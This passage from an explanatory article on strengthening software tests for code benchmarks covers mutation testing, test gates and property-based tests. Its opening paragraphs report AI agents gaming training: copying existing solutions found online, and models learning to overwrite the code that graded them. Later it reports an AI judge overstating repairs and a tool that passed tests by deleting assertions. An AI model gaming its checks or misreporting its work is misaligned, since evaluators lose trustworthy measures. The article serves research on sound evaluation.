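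The Qwen team also found shortcuts that work across many tasks. In 4.3% of training attempts, the agent looked for an existing solution, for example on the internet. These attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. After the team added the task filter and monitored the agent's behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks it solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Stricter tests would not necessarily catch a copied fix, because it may be correct.

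A model can also learn such habits by imitating examples before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the code that graded them. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their performance stalled instead of collapsing.

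## How can weak tests be strengthened without rejecting correct code?

A test that accepts a wrong program may need a new input, a check on more of the program's state or a stronger assertion, depending on why the program passed. But a stricter test can reject correct programs. To guard against both errors, researchers run each new test on a wrong program, which it should reject, and on at least one correct program, which it should accept. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, most rejected the correct program.

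### Finding out which repair a test needs

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* describes Reneri, a tool for cases where tests still pass after a method's body is removed. Reneri runs the tests with and without the body and compares what happens:

- If the program's state is the same just after the method returns, the test needs a new input.
- If the state differs there but every value the test can read is the same, the test needs another input or a way to look deeper into the program.
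- If a value the test can read differs, an assertion on that value would catch the missing body.

The test of the `Calculation` class, where `is_even` hides the wrong total, is an example of the second case.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues applied Reneri to 312 undetected removals in 15 Java projects. In 63% of them, the program reached a wrong state when the existing tests ran. In the other 37%, no assertion could have detected the removal without a new input.

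Earlier, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Test Oracle Assessment and Improvement*, tried to correct both kinds of error in assertions that developers place inside a program. A test generator searches for correct runs that an assertion rejects, and mutants reveal wrong runs that it accepts. The developer corrects the assertion after each example, and the search starts again. In five projects, this raised the fault detection rate by 48.6% on average. The method needs a developer because the tool can't determine which behaviour is intended.

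### Writing tests from surviving mutants

Language models can now do much of this work. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that updates tests after a code change breaks them. If no test runs the line containing a mutant, the system prompts for a test that does. If tests run the line but the mutant survives, it prompts for stronger assertions.

This division is cruder than Reneri's, because a mutant in an executed line can also survive when the tests lack the right input. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half of the surviving mutants needed a new input, so asking for stronger assertions would often be the wrong fix.

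Still, the information about mutants helped. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to update 571 outdated tests from ten Java projects, with and without the agent that analyses mutants:

| | With mutant analysis | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Updated tests that pass | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Line coverage | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Branch coverage | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Mutation score | 72.4% | 65.9% |

The version without mutant analysis had higher coverage but weaker tests, so someone who looked only at coverage would have chosen it. Tian and colleagues suggest that its coverage was higher because the model had only coverage to work on.

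In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used mutants to strengthen a benchmark. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must implement a written proposal for a large change to an existing system, such as Python or Kubernetes. The researchers had language models create 1,688 mutants, which were wrong versions of the reference solutions. Some lacked a proposed feature, some used a wrong value or condition, and others followed the wrong steps. All passed the tests of behaviour that should stay the same.

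Models then wrote 622 tests to reject wrong versions that the original tests had accepted, and 132 tests to raise coverage:

| | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 1,480 | 2,234 |
| Wrong versions rejected | 1,031 (61.1%) | 1,620 (96.0%) |
| Average line coverage | 60.1% | 78.5% |

The added tests run a lot of code that the original tests did not, so part of the improvement probably comes from new inputs rather than stricter checks of the old ones. The 96% is also not an estimate of how many new mistakes the tests would catch, because the models had access to these wrong versions when they wrote the tests.

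### When a stricter test is wrong

Suppose a function should return the longest word in a text:

```python
def test_longest_word():
    assert longest_word("red green black") == "green"
```

If the instructions don't say which word to return in a tie, "black" is just as correct, but this test rejects it.

Tests that reject correct code are a serious problem in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests also accept many wrong patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's hard tasks. According to Rajan, at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least about 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct solutions can make a task appear hard.

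Tests for programming contest problems can also reject correct code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in more than 4,000 of the about 12,000 problems in DeepMind Code Contests, the tests classified nearly all correct submissions as wrong. Such tests understate a model's ability when used in a benchmark, and in training they give a correct program no more reward than a wrong one.

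A new test can also turn a bug into the expected result. The faulty version of `largest` returns 0 for a list of only negative numbers. A tool that runs the function and copies its current output into an assertion would produce this:

```python
def test_negative_numbers():
    assert largest([-3, -1]) == 0
```

The test passes on the faulty function and may even raise the mutation score. But it fails as soon as someone fixes the bug.

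The system built by Tian and colleagues runs this risk. When an assertion fails after a code change, an agent compares the expected value with the actual one and revises the assertion to match the new behaviour. In one example the revision was correct, because the project had replaced the identifier that the test expected. An earlier tool, ReAccept, got the same test to pass by deleting the assertion.

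Tian and colleagues acknowledge that an assertion may also fail because the new code is wrong, in which case revising the assertion would hide the bug. They rely on developers to notice the bug when reviewing the change. Their success measure can't reveal such mistakes, because it counts an updated test as successful if it passes on the new code.

Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the expected results from the proposal. They instruct the model to assert what the proposal requires, not just that the result differs from the mutant's.

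### Running each new test on two programs

Rajan tested how well Claude Sonnet 4 could repair SWE-bench Verified tests that had accepted a wrong patch. He asked the model to write new tests that would reject the patch, then ran each one on the reference solution and discarded any that failed. He calls this check the *gate*.

The gate received 111 tests, of which 40 passed, 65 failed, and six caused errors or were skipped. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference solution.

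Many of these tests were wrong. Rajan examined six failing tests from an earlier run without the gate and found a bug in each. One test asserted that a Django function decodes HTML characters, although its purpose is to encode them. Another passed the same argument to a function twice.

A model acting as a judge also read the tests and decided whether each one would reject the wrong patch it was written for. Over four runs, it said yes 92 times. Rajan then ran those tests on both programs:

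| Result of running the test | One run without the gate | Three runs with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the reference and rejects the wrong patch | 5 | 26 |
| Rejects the reference | 14 | 0 |
| Accepts both | 0 | 16 |
| No clear result | 5 | 26 |

Of the 61 claims with a clear result, 30 were wrong. The gate removed tests that reject the reference solution, but it can't detect a test that accepts everything. Catching such a test also requires running it on the incorrect patch.

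In the run without the gate, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Test results can also mislead if the setup is faulty. One of Rajan's scripts skipped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code and then ran the tests anyway, so a test that failed on the partial patch might still have passed on the complete one. He changed the script to stop with an error when part of a patch doesn't fit. In the runs with the gate, another mistake gave the test writer the wrong text for 19 of 20 patches, so those runs provide little evidence of how many tasks the gate could help to repair.

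Rajan later applied the full check on a larger scale, to the 324 wrong fixes in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. For 290 of them, Rajan obtained a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong fix. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

A test added to reject one wrong program shows only that this program no longer passes. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that would pass the tests in 100 tasks from the new version, and it found some in 23 of them. In one, a security option rejected only the two arguments that the tests used. All 23 tasks now have a test that rejects those patches, but another search could find others.

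### Why one reference solution is not enough

The test of `longest_word` would pass the full check if the reference solution returned "green" and the wrong program returned "red". But it would reject a correct program that returned "black", which is just as long. One reference solution isn't enough to tell which parts of its behaviour the task requires and which are incidental.

Such choices are common in real projects. In R2E-Gym, Rajan found that 59% of the 485 passing patches he compared differed from the reference only on inputs the issue doesn't describe. He attributes this to the many valid ways of adding a feature. A test based on one of these differences could easily reject a good solution. The reference can also be wrong, as in the cases where a patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

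An experiment on DeepSWE shows how hard it is to tell whether a new test is too strict. Rajan wrote tests for eight tasks to reject the 12 patches that models had judged wrong. He then ran them on all 437 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. The new tests rejected the 12 patches and 19 others. Nobody has reviewed those 19, so the tests may have caught more wrong patches than he intended, or they may be too strict and reject valid alternatives.

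One safeguard is to test only behaviour that the instructions specify. Peng and colleagues reject any added test that uses the program's internal parts, or a new name that doesn't appear in the proposal. An agent can therefore organise its code differently from the reference and still pass. If the model can't detect a mutant under these rules, it must report the mutant instead of testing private code.

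These rules may not remove every hidden requirement. When Peng and colleagues gave agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces from the reference solution, Claude Opus 5 solved 34% of the tasks instead of 14%. They conclude that agents struggle to turn a proposal into a detailed plan. It could also be that some tests depend on interface details that the proposal leaves open, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

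A stronger safeguard is to run new tests on many correct solutions. Chambon and colleagues could do this because contest problems come with programs by many people. They used a language model only to write code that generates inputs, then ran these inputs through up to ten human solutions that had passed the existing tests. They accepted a set of 15 inputs only if at least two solutions gave the same answers to all of them, and used those answers as the expected results.

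They then ran the accepted tests on the problem's other human solutions. If a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, there are three possible explanations:

- The input breaks the rules of the problem, so the test is invalid.
- The solution is wrong, and the old tests had missed the mistake.
- The problem has several valid answers, and the test accepts only one.

Chambon and colleagues therefore let the tests reject up to 25% of the solutions labelled correct. If they allowed no rejections, they would have to discard every test that exposes a mistake in a supposedly correct solution, but a very high cap would keep many tests that reject valid programs. They also require the tests that check correctness to accept no more than 5% of wrong solutions.

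Discarding every problem where new tests cause many failures may leave mainly easy problems whose original tests were already good enough. Chambon and colleagues set their limits after examining small groups of problems by hand, so 25% is a practical compromise for this dataset, not a general standard. Solutions that agree can still be wrong, because two programmers can make the same mistake.

Most software projects have only one reference solution for a change. Patches by other agents can help reveal a test that is too strict, but someone still has to decide which of those patches are correct.

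### When there is no single right answer

A *property-based test* checks conditions that every correct result must meet, usually on many automatically generated inputs. For `largest`, two conditions are enough:

```python
def check_largest(numbers):
    result = largest(numbers)
    assert result in numbers
    assert all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

The tester doesn't need to know the answer for each list. The faulty `largest` fails on any list of only negative numbers because it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Every correct version passes, however it works.

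The same approach solves the problem with `longest_word`. The test can check that the result is a word from the text and that no other word is longer. It then accepts both "green" and "black" but rejects "red".

Properties can be too weak, just like other assertions. The first condition for `largest` would accept a function that always returns the first number in the list, and the second would accept one that always returns a huge number. Together they accept only the right answer, but for more complicated programs a complete set of conditions is often hard to find. Mutants can help show which conditions are missing.

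A *metamorphic test* checks a relation between two runs, as the earlier test of the exponential function did. If you subtract 10 from every number in a list, the largest number must also fall by 10. For [3, 8, 5], the faulty function correctly returns 8. For [−7, −2, −5], it returns 0 instead of −2, so the test fails. But a function that wrongly returns the smallest number would pass, so a metamorphic test is safest when combined with other checks.

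Testers of scientific programs may also have to decide how close a result must be to the expected one. Rajan deliberately corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, for example by scaling the numbers. The graders for five tasks accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables in which other values were missing.

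Rajan could fix four of the five graders without rejecting the reference output. The fifth accepts a map of a physical property even if every value is 34% too high. A stricter limit would reject this map, but it might also reject valid methods that tend to underestimate the values. He left that grader unchanged because an expert in the field has to decide how large an error is acceptable.
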